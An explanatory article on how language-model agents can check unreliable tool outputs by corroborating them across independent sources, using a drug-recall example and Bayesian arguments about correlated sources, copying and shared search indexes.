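# Corroboration across sources and tools as a check on unreliable observations in language-model agents

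## What does it mean for an agent to corroborate an observation?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, calls tools as well as writing text. The tools are other programs, such as a web search, a database, a calculator or a stock-control system. An observation is whatever a tool returns after a call, such as a page of search results, a row of data or an error message. An observation is corroborated when another observation that could have contradicted it supports it instead. Agents need corroboration because they act on what their tools return, and some of it is wrong.

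The basic design dates from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which described an agent that adds the observation it receives at each step to its context (the running record of its observations and actions) and chooses its next action from that context. Between actions, the model may write a "thought", a piece of reasoning in ordinary language that stays in the context and influences later steps but doesn't change the outside world or bring back an observation. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal-assistant agent that still follows the same cycle of thought, action and observation. Kraishan (2026) notes in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that developers now also train models to call tools directly. Because each observation stays in the context, a wrong one can mislead every later step.

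Suppose an agent manages a pharmacy's stock and must find out whether the manufacturer has recalled batch 17231510A of some vitamin B12 (cyanocobalamin) tablets before it takes the boxes off the shelf. The batch is real, one of three that Glenmark Pharmaceuticals Europe recalled in October 2024 after stability tests showed an unknown impurity outside the specified limit. MHRA's *Class 3 Medicines Recall* (2024), the notice from the UK's medicines regulator, told pharmacies and wholesalers to stop supplying the tablets, quarantine the remaining stock and return it. The agent could leave suspect tablets on sale if it misses a recall, or throw out good medicine if it wrongly concludes that there is one.

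### How an observation goes wrong

In the simplest case, a call fails outright and the agent receives an error message, perhaps because the search timed out, the tool has disappeared, or a software update renamed a parameter. Kraishan calls these loud failures. In a quiet failure, the call reports success and returns a value in the right format but with the wrong content. Such a wrong observation is more commonly called a silent error. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of these errors. *RITE* (2026), an evaluation of shopping agents, limits the term to wrong values that reach the agent during a task, excluding failures that arise only in the agent's own reasoning or memory.

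An agent should be especially suspicious of an empty result when searching for a recall. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SilentProbe* that an agent cannot tell a query that matched no records from one the server failed to understand, since both calls report success. On one commercial service for finding people, a search for the job title "vp" returned 28,417 records, but "vice_president" returned none because the term was not in the service's vocabulary. When the company size was in the wrong format, the service ignored that condition and returned 160,884 records, the same number as without it. A database that lists the pharmacy's tablets under "cyanocobalamin" might return nothing for "vitamin B12", and the agent could conclude that there was no recall.

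Results can also be incomplete without any sign of it. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". If the pharmacy's batch is record 1,001, the agent will not find it. A page that was correct when the search engine stored its copy may also be out of date by the time the agent reads it. And sometimes the tools all work correctly but return a web page whose author was mistaken or lying.

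Sun and colleagues trace wrong tool outputs to three causes: the input the agent supplies, the context of the call, and the tool itself. A mistyped batch number is an input error, and an outdated search index is a fault in the tool. Errors of context are less obvious. For example, MHRA (2026) warned of falsified 15 mg pens of the injectable drug Mounjaro that carried a batch number genuine for the 7.5 mg pen. An agent that looked up the number without the dose could quarantine good 7.5 mg pens, even though it had typed the number correctly and the search had worked.

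Not all of these errors need a check. Sun and colleagues call an error critical only if it is large enough to make the task's outcome worse. A wrong pack size in the recall notice would probably not change what the pharmacy does, but a wrong batch number would lead it to the wrong boxes.

### Three checks on one recall

Suppose the agent's first search, in mid-October 2024, returns a page that lists batch 17231510A with an expiry date of 30 November 2024. The boxes on the shelf have the same batch number but an expiry date of 31 December 2024. The agent has to work out whether these are the recalled tablets or whether something is wrong with the page.

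An agent could check a search result by retrying, which means running the same call or the same task again. Repeating the call helps with transient faults, such as timeouts or garbled responses, which may be gone on the next identical call, but not with persistent faults, which recur on every identical call. If a page contains the wrong date, the second search will most likely return the same page and the same date. If the search engine returns a stored copy of its first response, the two results will always match, so their agreement adds no support.

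Running the whole task again gives the agent a somewhat better chance of finding different evidence, because it may choose other search terms or open other pages. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, warn that an improvement on the second attempt doesn't show that the agent checked anything, since it can find correct evidence by luck. They therefore use an ordinary second attempt as the baseline for judging whether an explicit instruction to verify helps.

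Asking another search engine is a form of cross-check, which means calling a different tool, source or method to test an earlier observation. This could expose a fault in the first engine, such as an outdated index or a misread query. The second engine may also find pages that the first one missed, and these could easily mislead the agent. One might be Numark's *Class 3 Medicines Recall* (2024), a repost of the regulator's notice for pharmacies. Another might be the official letter by Fazakerley (2024), in *Class 3 Medicines Recall*, which passed the notice on to Scotland's health service. Both give the same wrong date, 30 November 2024, so the agent would now have several pages that agree on it, one of them from a government office.

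The remaining option is to check the regulator's own register. A primary source is the document or record that first establishes a fact, and the regulator's notice comes close to that for the recall itself. Checking it could expose an invented recall, a copying error on a website or an outdated repost. In mid-October, though, it would not have exposed the wrong expiry date, because the MHRA's original letter of 3 October also gave 30 November for this batch. Glenmark had supplied the wrong date, and the MHRA corrected its notice only on 24 October.

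From that day on, the same check would have worked. Community Pharmacy England's *MHRA Class 3 Medicines Recall* (2024), another repost, added the correction on the day it appeared, while Numark's page kept showing the old date. An agent that compared the two reposts would have found the disagreement and could have resolved it by checking the register.

Mistakes of this kind at the source have occurred more than once. Altaire Pharmaceuticals' *Altaire Issues Correction to 08.22.2019 Recall Announcement for Veterinary Ophthalmic Products* (2019) corrected lot numbers, the field an agent would try to match, one day after the company announced its recall. In the summer of 2026 BSO, a service body for health care in Northern Ireland, listed a corrected defect notice for a gabapentin oral solution, again because the company had given the wrong expiry date for one batch.

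Registers also have another kind of gap, which matters when the agent finds no entry. In the United States, a company may announce a recall well before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finishes classifying it and posts an entry, according to FDA's *Enforcement Reports*. Recalls appear sooner on a separate FDA list based on press releases and other notices, but FDA's *Additional Information about Recalls* notes that the list does not include every recall. An agent that finds no entry in either place on the day of a company's announcement has therefore learned very little about whether the announcement is genuine.

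### Origins, echoes and independence

Three terms help describe what went wrong with the expiry date. The origin of a claim's support is the act of measuring, reporting or recording that the support ultimately comes from. The origin for the date of 30 November was Glenmark's message to the regulator. Numark's page and the Scottish letter were echoes of it, meaning copies or paraphrases that add no evidence of their own. The date was a common error, meaning an error made once, at a shared origin or component, that appears in every source depending on it.

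Sources can share a search index as well as a document. Two search tools that look different to the agent may query the same index, and an old copy of a page in that index will then turn up in both. Tao and Yin make a related point about data agents. These agents can inspect raw rows, documentation or joined tables as separate ways to recover a correct answer, but all of these may depend on one source file and one piece of software.

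Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, call the origin of a piece of evidence its "evidence root", and use "false corroboration" for several citations that share a root. In their example, search agents all answer 1945, but one cites two pages with separate roots and another cites three pages with a single root. Counting citations would favour the second agent, even though its evidence is weaker.

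Two sources are independent if, given the truth, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. The definition holds the truth fixed because good sources usually agree simply by being right, so their independence has to be judged by what happens when one of them errs. The regulator's notice and the reposts made from it were all wrong because Glenmark gave the wrong date, and they would most likely all have been right if it had given the correct one. Probability theory expresses this as a formula in which agreement counts for more the less likely it would be if the claim were false.

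None of this requires that the sources belong to different organisations. The date printed on the boxes comes from Glenmark as well, but from a different act of recording: somebody set it when the company packed the tablets, months before anyone drew up the recall notice. A slip in the later message would leave the boxes untouched. The printed date is therefore a better check on the notice than any number of websites, even though it comes from the company that made the mistake. (If the slip had been in the company's production database, and both the boxes and the message took the date from there, this would no longer hold.)

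This also means that a document can be the primary source for one fact while only repeating another source on a second. The regulator's notice established what pharmacies had to do with the tablets, but it repeated the expiry date that the company had given the regulator. An agent that ranks sources only by how official they are would miss this difference.

### Confidence scores and repeated answers

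Asking a model how confident it is in an observation is a common technique, but it doesn't corroborate the observation, because it adds no new one to the context. The model's confidence may rise after the agent has read three reposts, although the evidence is no better than it was after the first. The answer can still be useful when the observation clashes with something the model learned in training. Sun and colleagues give the example of a person who multiplies 120 by 131 on a calculator and knows beforehand roughly how large the result should be and that it must end in zero. A model can catch some faulty outputs the same way. But it has no such expectation about the expiry date of one batch of tablets. The date 30 November 2024 is plausible, and it was correct for another batch in the same notice.

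Some tools attach a confidence score to their output, and Sun and colleagues list well-calibrated scores among the clues that a tool has made an error. They describe cases where a tool is confidently wrong as much harder, and suggest checking whether different tools conflict or whether the same tool gives different results over several trials.

The other technique is to have the model answer the same question several times and take the majority answer. Yao and colleagues used it as a baseline, with 21 chains of reasoning per question and no tool calls. Voting can correct mistakes that occur in only some of the chains. If the model misreads a row of the batch table in one of 21 attempts, the other 20 will outvote the mistake. However, all 21 attempts read the same table, so an error in the table will lead them all to the same wrong answer.

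Repeated answers can still help an agent decide when to look for outside evidence. In one setup that Yao and colleagues tried, the system switched to searching Wikipedia whenever the most common answer made up less than half of the samples. The vote only triggered the search, and any corroboration had to come from what the search found. Tao and Yin make a similar distinction when they score agents. They do not count rethinking an answer as validation, which requires a new tool call that brings in evidence relevant to the task. They also record separately whether the agent reaches the correct answer, since the new call may return bad evidence, or the agent may get good evidence and still keep its first conclusion.

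### Judging a check

An agent deciding whether to make another call, or a developer deciding whether to require one, therefore faces three questions. The first is whether the check reduces error. It may increase it, since an agent that already has the corrected notice can open an outdated repost and revert to the old information. The second is whether the check shares the error of the original observation. The retry, the second search engine and the register all gave the wrong expiry date until 24 October, but the boxes on the shelf had the correct one. The third is whether the check is worth the time and money. The original recall letter gave pharmacies five days to act, so a pharmacy with one doubtful batch has time for a few more searches and a phone call to the manufacturer. A wholesaler whose agent screens thousands of batches every night has to pay for each additional call thousands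 of times, mostly for batches that nobody has recalled.

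## How much does agreement among sources prove?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much each agreeing source should raise an agent's confidence in a claim. The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. After each observation, the agent multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting that observation if the claim is true divided by the chance if it is false.

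Suppose the agent asks several sources whether a manufacturer has recalled a batch. It starts with even odds, and each source answers correctly 80% of the time, whether or not there is a recall. A yes is then four times as likely if there is a recall (80%) as if there is none (20%), so the first yes raises the odds of a recall from 1:1 to 4:1. If the sources are independent, a second and third yes each multiply the odds by four again, to 16:1 and then 64:1, a probability of 98.5%.

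If the second and third sources copy the first, they will report a recall whenever it does, whether or not there was one. Once the first has reported a recall, the chance that they will too is 100% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds of a recall therefore stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, as they were after the agent read the first source.

Many sources are only partly independent. Suppose the second site copies the first half of the time and checks for itself the other half. If the first site reports a recall, the second will also report one 90% of the time if there is a recall and 60% of the time if there is none. The ratio is 1.5, so the second report raises the odds of a recall from 4:1 to 6:1 (86%). An independent source would have raised them to 16:1 (94%).

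The starting odds matter too. For an agent that screens thousands of batches every night, even odds are much too high a starting point. If one batch in a thousand is under recall, three independent yes answers raise the odds of a recall from 1:999 to 64:999, which is still only a 6% chance.

Multiplying the ratios in this way requires the sources to be independent given whether the claim is true. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, point out that two testimonies can be independent in a looser sense and still be no more trustworthy than one. Independence given the truth is enough to make two testimonies more trustworthy than one, but they show that a weaker condition is also enough.

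### Agreement on one of many answers

Agreement on an expiry date is stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no answer because a date can take many more than two values. Suppose ten dates are equally plausible before the search, each source is right 80% of the time, and a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong dates. The odds on any one date start at 1 to 9. A source gives that date 80% of the time if that date is correct and about 2.2% of the time if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 36. One report brings the odds to 4 to 1, the same as for a yes-or-no question. A second independent report of the same date brings them to 144 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, and a third to 5,184 to 1 instead of 64 to 1.

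Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when a question has more possible wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, two sources that are both wrong must agree, because there is only one wrong answer. If the question asks for a date and there are nine equally likely wrong dates, two sources that are wrong independently will agree only a ninth of the time.

The advantage shrinks if mistakes tend to produce the same value. The wrong date in the Glenmark recall belonged to another batch in the same notice, so two people copying the table could each have slipped by a row and arrived at it separately. Separate sources also tend to make the same mistake by giving old prices, default settings or last year's figures.

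Philosophers have argued about a similar case with witnesses. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) describes two witnesses to a robbery who both name Steve, and two others who both say it was Steve, Martin or David. Each pair agrees completely, but the first agreement is more striking because it is more specific. On Olsson's reading, L. Jonathan Cohen had gone further and claimed that the less probable a statement is beforehand, the more probable it becomes once witnesses agree on it. In *Corroborating Testimony, Probability and Surprise* (2002), Olsson replied that the opposite is true in the most straightforward case, and that something like Cohen's claim holds only where the agreement would be surprising. Bovens, Fitelson and colleagues defended Cohen in *Too odd (not) to be true?* (2002) by arguing that he meant independent witnesses and that Olsson's were not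 independent in the standard sense. Olsson answered that the defence failed. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, treats the effect Cohen described as real but curious.

Both results appear in the arithmetic above. Going from two possible dates to ten lowers the starting probability of each date from 50% to 10%, but it also makes a false match much rarer, so two agreeing sources prove more. On the recall question, a source gives a yes 20% of the time when there is no recall, however rare recalls are. Lowering the starting probability of a recall from 50% to 10% therefore lowers the probability after two yes answers from 94% to 64%. An agent should consider both how unlikely an answer seemed at first and how easily a wrong source could have produced it.

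Agreement among sources that guess at random also proves nothing. A source that picks one of ten dates at random is no more likely to give the right date than any other, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and any number of such sources will leave the odds unchanged. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, sums up the formal result as a requirement that witnesses have some individual credibility. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) reports an exception for testimonies that also agree on incidental details.

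### Majority votes and common errors

Sources often disagree, and the simplest response is to follow the majority. If three independent sources are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

This figure is lower than the 98.5% for three agreeing sources because it includes the cases where they split. A yes and a no from equally reliable sources cancel out, so a two-to-one majority is only as reliable as a single source, or 80%. The same is true of a 12-to-11 majority.

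Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises quickly, to 94.2% with five sources and 98.8% with eleven. Condorcet's jury theorem generalizes this result. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows.

A majority of sources is wrong more often when the sources can share an error. Suppose that something misleads all three sources at once in 10% of cases, as Glenmark's message did, but each source is still right 80% of the time overall. Each must then be right in eight-ninths of the remaining cases. Two or more sources will still be wrong by coincidence in 3.4% of those remaining cases, which is 3.1% of all cases. The majority therefore errs 13.1% of the time, compared with 10.4% for independent sources.

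A shared error doesn't make a majority vote of three sources much less accurate, but the difference grows as sources are added. With eleven independent sources, the majority would be wrong 1.2% of the time. If the sources share the error, the majority is wrong at least 10% of the time no matter how many are added, because extra votes only correct mistakes the sources make independently. An agent that measured each source's accuracy separately would find 80% in both cases, so it could not tell whether the sources shared an error.

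In this example, unanimity becomes suspicious as the number of sources grows. If three sources agree, they are right 86% of the time, but if 19 agree, they are more likely to be wrong than right. Nineteen sources that each erred independently one time in nine would all be right only about 11% of the time, so unanimity suggests a shared error. Lachlan Gunn and others reported a similar effect for witnesses at police line-ups. *Too good to be true*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, objected that their conclusion probably depended heavily on an assumption of independence. The same objection applies to the 19 sources, because unanimity is unsurprising if some questions are so easy that every source gets them right.

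Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, built this kind of limit into Condorcet's theorem. They argue that the original theorem fits a jury in which each member sees the crime scene from a different position and so has separate evidence. Real jurors hear the same evidence in court. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, it may mislead them all. Somebody who knew the defendant was guilty and had watched ten jurors wrongly vote "not guilty" would expect the eleventh to do the same. If the jurors' errors were independent, the first ten votes would give no reason to expect this.

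In their model, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. The jurors' errors are independent only once the evidence is fixed, and each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority reaches the ideal interpretation approaches 1. But the probability that the verdict is correct approaches only the probability that the evidence was not misleading. Earlier work on jurors who follow opinion leaders had usually found that the probability of a correct majority still approaches 1, but more slowly, as long as the votes are not too highly correlated.

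Dietrich and List calculate how sure a court can be after a unanimous vote. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, and the jurors' shared evidence points the right way 90% of the time in either case, a unanimous guilty vote can make guilt at most 90% likely, however large the jury. A court that required 95% could never convict on such evidence. The same limit applies when a model votes on its own repeated answers, as in Yao and colleagues' baseline.

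### The effective number of sources

Most sources are only partly independent, and a simple formula gives the number of fully independent sources that would be equally informative. Suppose n sources each estimate a number, such as a company's revenue, and the agent averages the estimates. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average (its expected squared error, if the sources have no bias) is the variance of one source divided by n. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, that variance is multiplied by 1 + r(n − 1). The effective number of sources is therefore n/(1 + r(n − 1)), meaning that the average is only as accurate as one taken from that many independent sources.

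| Sources consulted | Effective number, r = 0 | Effective number, r = 0.1 | Effective number, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | none | 10 | 2 |

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and the next ninety add almost nothing. With a correlation of r, the effective number of independent sources cannot exceed 1/r, however many an agent consults. Even a correlation of 0.1, which an agent could easily overlook, limits the effective number to ten, so consulting more sources soon takes more effort than the added evidence justifies.

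The formula assumes that the errors average out to zero, that all sources are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, traces the formula to survey sampling and shows that it is also exact for Bayesian updating if the errors follow a normal distribution. Real sources tend to come in groups, such as five reposts of one notice and two of another, which a single value of r describes poorly. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the sources share on every question.

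Treating correlated sources as a smaller number of independent ones is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes. In the example with the 10% common error, the correlation between any two sources' errors is 0.44, which implies that any number of them is worth at most 2.25 independent sources. Yet the majority vote of a large enough group is wrong only 10% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote of three independent sources.

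### Is varied evidence always stronger?

So far everything has favoured a new source over a repeat of the old one. Philosophers of science call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than the same amount of evidence of one kind. In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) found exceptions to the thesis.

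In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. The scientist doesn't know which kind it is. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, a randomiser gives a positive report 20% of the time, and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. If the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, one positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to 69%. A second positive report from another such instrument raises it to 84%, but a second from the same instrument raises it to 88%.

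The same instrument does better here because a randomiser that seldom gives positive reports would be unlikely to give two in a row, so the second report also suggests that the instrument is reliable. This matters most when the scientist had little confidence in the instrument to begin with. Two instruments are better whenever 2(1 − a)(1 − s) is less than 1, where a is the chance that a randomiser gives a positive report and s is the chance that an instrument is reliable. With both chances at 50%, for example, two positive reports make the hypothesis 90% likely if they come from different instruments and 83% likely if they come from the same one.

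Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report can lower confidence in the hypothesis if it comes from the same instrument but concerns a different prediction. Suppose the instrument is probably unreliable, an unreliable instrument reports at random and gives a positive result 90% of the time, and neither prediction is likely to come true even if the hypothesis is correct. Two positive reports then mostly suggest that the instrument gives positive reports about everything. An agent could have the same problem with a search tool that returns a "recall" for every batch number the agent enters. One remedy Bovens and Hartmann consider is calibration, which means first testing the instrument on cases with known answers, such as artefacts with dates chiselled into them. The agent could look up a batch it already knows is safe.

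These exceptions depend on how an unreliable instrument fails. A randomiser produces a fresh result each time, much like a tool with a transient fault. A search engine with an outdated index returns the same wrong page on every identical call, so a second matching result gives no information about its reliability. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) replaced the model's randomisers with systematically biased sources, and the thesis held again. When he also allowed sources to be partly independent, the thesis failed in some cases, but according to Claveau and Grenier, only where the sources were very likely to be unreliable.

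*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that an unreliable instrument in both of these models delivers completely irrelevant information. In its own model, an instrument is either reliable with some random error, or biased but not so biased that it always gives the same answer. Replicating a study can still confirm more than varied evidence does. In a medical example published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, this happens if a sponsored study has less than a 21% chance of a false positive.

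The dispute gives an agent no reason to count reposts as evidence. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, each report is a new measurement, even when it comes from the same instrument, whereas a repost involves no measurement. The exceptions do show that an agent with an untested tool can sometimes learn more by testing that tool again than by using another untested one, provided the tool's faults are random.

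### Many readings of one document

Dietrich and List assume that jurors make independent mistakes when they interpret the evidence. Even this assumption may not hold for several calls to the same language model, and Bara's preprint measures how far their mistakes are from being independent.

Bara calls a new report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information about the question to the reports the system already has. The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a computer network poses as many. Formally, if Θ is the unknown fact, R the existing reports and Z the new one, the condition is I(Θ; Z | R) = 0. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ, on average, for someone who already knows R. Because the definition depends on R, a report that adds nothing for one agent can still be useful to another that has read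 less.

A second report on the same document isn't necessarily a Sybil, because it may pick up something that the first one missed. There is a limit, however. All the reports made from a document, taken together, cannot contain more information about Θ than the document does. (A model may add facts that it remembers from training, but those have another origin.)

Bara works out this limit for numerical estimates. The document has a random error with variance σ², and each reading adds its own error with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the average of m readings has a variance of σ² + ν²/m. More readings shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first, so rereading can at best recover what the document contains. If the reading errors have a correlation of γ, the variance cannot fall below σ² + γν², because averaging doesn't remove the error that the readings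 share.

The experiment tested this with more than 20,000 calls to one small language model. Bara invented companies, drew a true quarterly revenue for each (500 on average) and wrote memos whose figures had random errors with a standard deviation of 50. A memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, the second as a percentage of the first, and the third as growth on the previous quarter, and the model had to work out the total. The model could not have learned the answers in training, and its guesses from a company's name alone were almost unrelated to the true revenue.

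Bara then combined the reports in several ways. Each method produced a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time, and a method's coverage is the share of cases in which its range did. The naive method treated every report as an independent observation. Over 300 companies with one memo each, its coverage was 0.940 with one report and 0.263 with 32. Its ranges narrowed as though each report came from a separate memo, and with 32 reports its typical error was more than five times as large as the method implied.

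Bara also kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them, which showed that having many reports was not in itself the problem. The naive method had a coverage of 0.400 when all 16 reports came from one memo and 0.927 when each report had its own memo. A second method, which took into account which reports shared a memo, had a coverage of 0.860 with one memo and 0.927 with separate memos.

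The second method still fell short on single memos because it assumed that separate calls made independent reading errors. Using 100 other companies, Bara estimated that the reading errors of separate calls on the same memo had a correlation of 0.719, so nearly three-quarters of the variance in those errors was shared. Going from one reading to 32 lowered the standard deviation of the total error only from about 96 to 87, whereas independent reading errors would have lowered it to about 52. By the effective-number formula with Bara's estimates, 32 readings are equivalent to about 1.2 independent reports.

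A third method that included this correlation had coverage between 0.940 and 0.953 throughout. Bara decided to test it only after seeing the simpler method fail, and presents it as exploratory, although the estimate of 0.719 came from separate data. That estimate also comes from only one model, which was poor at arithmetic, and one kind of invented memo. Every call went to the same model, so the experiment cannot show how much of the correlation would disappear if a different model did some of the reading.

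### Why the reports don't reveal a shared origin

These corrections only work if the agent knows which reports share an origin. Bara proves that it cannot, in general, work this out from the reports. Suppose two sources, each right 70% of the time, both answer yes to a question with even starting odds. The probability of yes is 70% if the second source copied the first, but about 84.5% if they are independent. The agent sees the same two answers in both cases, so any rule based on those answers alone must give the same probability in both. The correct values are 14.5 percentage points apart, so the rule must be off by at least 7.2 points in one of the cases. If the rule chooses its number at random, the same bound applies to its average error.

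Similar wording may be a useful clue to copying, but the proof shows that no method works in every case. To see how badly one common method could fail, Bara tested a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their written explanations and counted each group as one source. Each trial had four reports, which came either from one memo or from four. Bara also gave the reports either similar or dissimilar explanations, without changing the estimates, and tested all four combinations for each of 200 companies.

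Dissimilar wording raised the number of groups the program found by 1.425 on average. Having four memos instead of one raised it by 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the four reports came from one memo, dissimilar wording also lowered the coverage of the resulting estimates by 0.125. Adjusting the program's similarity threshold could not solve the problem, because at every setting the program either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs from different memos or split at least 84.6% of the pairs from the same memo.

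The test was harsher than ordinary use would be. Bara took the explanations from fixed templates that described the task in general terms and did not draw on the individual memo or the model's own reasoning. The wording therefore could not reflect where a report came from, so the memos could be expected to have almost no effect. The result shows that rewording alone can cause such a program to err, but not how often this happens with real web pages, where copies may also repeat an original's distinctive mistakes.

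A record of what each report was based on would be more reliable than the report's wording, but Bara notes that such records have gaps. Sources may conceal what they copied, and two datasets with separate records may still draw on the same population or the same faulty sensor. A record can therefore reveal that two reports share an origin, but finding no shared origin does not prove that they are independent.

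## Why do separate search results often share one origin?

Search results often share an origin because publishers copy from one another before a search engine finds their pages. Several search tools may also draw on the same index. The wrong expiry date in the Glenmark recall spread through copying, much as news stories do, though news stories often spread to far more pages.

### Copies made by publishers

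A news agency such as Reuters or the Associated Press sells its stories to other outlets, which may publish them with few changes. A newspaper group may run one article in all its papers. Outlets also license articles from one another. Companies and governments send out press releases hoping that many outlets will repeat them.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common this copying is. They randomly sampled 200,000 English-language articles by 6,877 outlets from a public news archive for 2017 to 2019. Their program split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences, then compared articles from different outlets by their Jaccard overlap. This is the number of distinct sequences that two articles share, divided by the number that appear in either, and it ranges from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared).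 The program linked two articles if their estimated overlap was at least 0.6, and it found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of the sample.

The real share is probably higher. The sample held only about 28% of the archive, so if an article had just one copy, there was roughly a 72% chance that the copy was missing. Most of the 12,243 groups of linked articles included articles from only two outlets, but 165 included articles from between 11 and 50.

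The researchers also labelled 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match. In 52 pairs both outlets carried the same agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 one had licensed the article. Eight pairs reproduced a press release, and one came from an aggregator, a site that republishes other outlets' articles. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages, but removing such text hardly changed the overall figure of 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted the labels. When two researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing its drafts, they agreed with each other every time on whether the match was real, meaning that one article depended on the other or both depended on a common source.

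Press releases probably account for more copying than eight pairs in 150 suggest, because reporters often reword them and the program finds only near-identical text. Metales and colleagues cite a 2008 study of British national newspapers in which most articles relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material. In the United States, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found Associated Press stories in 1,664 groups of duplicate articles, more than for any other provider.

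Search tools sometimes return one of these copies instead of the original. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 by giving them excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for the source of each. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of the ten excerpts from the Texas Tribune. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, even though USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that downloads pages for it. Blocking a crawler can hide the original while leaving its copies available. In an earlier test by the same publication, *How ChatGPT misrepresents publisher content*, ChatGPT linked to a site that had plagiarised an entire New York Times article. An agent that found both the copy and the original might count them as two sources because they have different publishers.

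### Shared data and circular reporting

Reference sites often copy individual values instead of whole articles. Dozens of pages may all give a town's population from the same census table. Since each site writes its own text around the number, a program that looks for near-identical wording would not detect the shared source.

Such claims are likely to pass through Wikipedia, because so many searches lead to it. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found it in the results for 81% of queries to ordinary Google Search. OpenAI's search model cited it for 49% of queries, and Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, cited it for 28%.

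Copying can also run in a circle, when a page cites a source that had copied from it. In July 2008, Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called a "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. British newspapers then used the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited a 2010 Telegraph article as evidence for it. Eric Randall told the story in *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (New Yorker, 2014). An agent that followed the citation would have found the same name in a national newspaper. It would have had to check the Wikipedia article's edit history to learn that the name appeared on Wikipedia first.

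An answer can also cite several pages when only one of them supports it. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. On 19 December 2025, hours before Jake Paul was due to box Anthony Joshua, Google's AI Overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but this was not circular reporting, because only one contained the claim, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

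### Machine-written copies

Language models make it easy to produce copies that are hard to recognize. Metales and colleagues had three models reword 200 news articles while keeping every fact, name and number. Their program linked none of the rewrites to the originals, although it caught 92% of copies that the researchers had edited the way newspapers edit agency stories. Their figure of 18.9% therefore leaves out almost all machine-written paraphrases, and the articles in the sample date from before such paraphrases became common.

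In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) estimated how often AI search tools cite machine-written pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and could extract the text of 19,154 cited pages. A detection program classed about 16% of these pages as machine-written, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The researchers treat 16% as a lower bound because the program missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written.

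A machine-written page can still be an independent source. A reporter may have used a model to write up original interviews, and the detector cannot distinguish that page from one a model put together from other websites. Grossman and colleagues found that, when asked about American politicians, Gemini relied on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, more than ordinary Google Search did. When Grokipedia launched in 2025, some of its articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, so an agent that checked one of them against Wikipedia would not be consulting an independent source.

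### Which index is behind the search tool?

A search engine answers a query by searching its index, a record of pages that its crawler downloaded earlier, rather than the live web. It then ranks the pages that match. Tools that share an index therefore share its gaps and outdated copies.

Google and Microsoft run their own crawlers and indexes for Google Search and Bing. Other services pass on results from another company's index. For example, DuckDuckGo has long taken most of its ordinary web links from Bing, and SerpAPI, a service for developers, collects results from Google Search.

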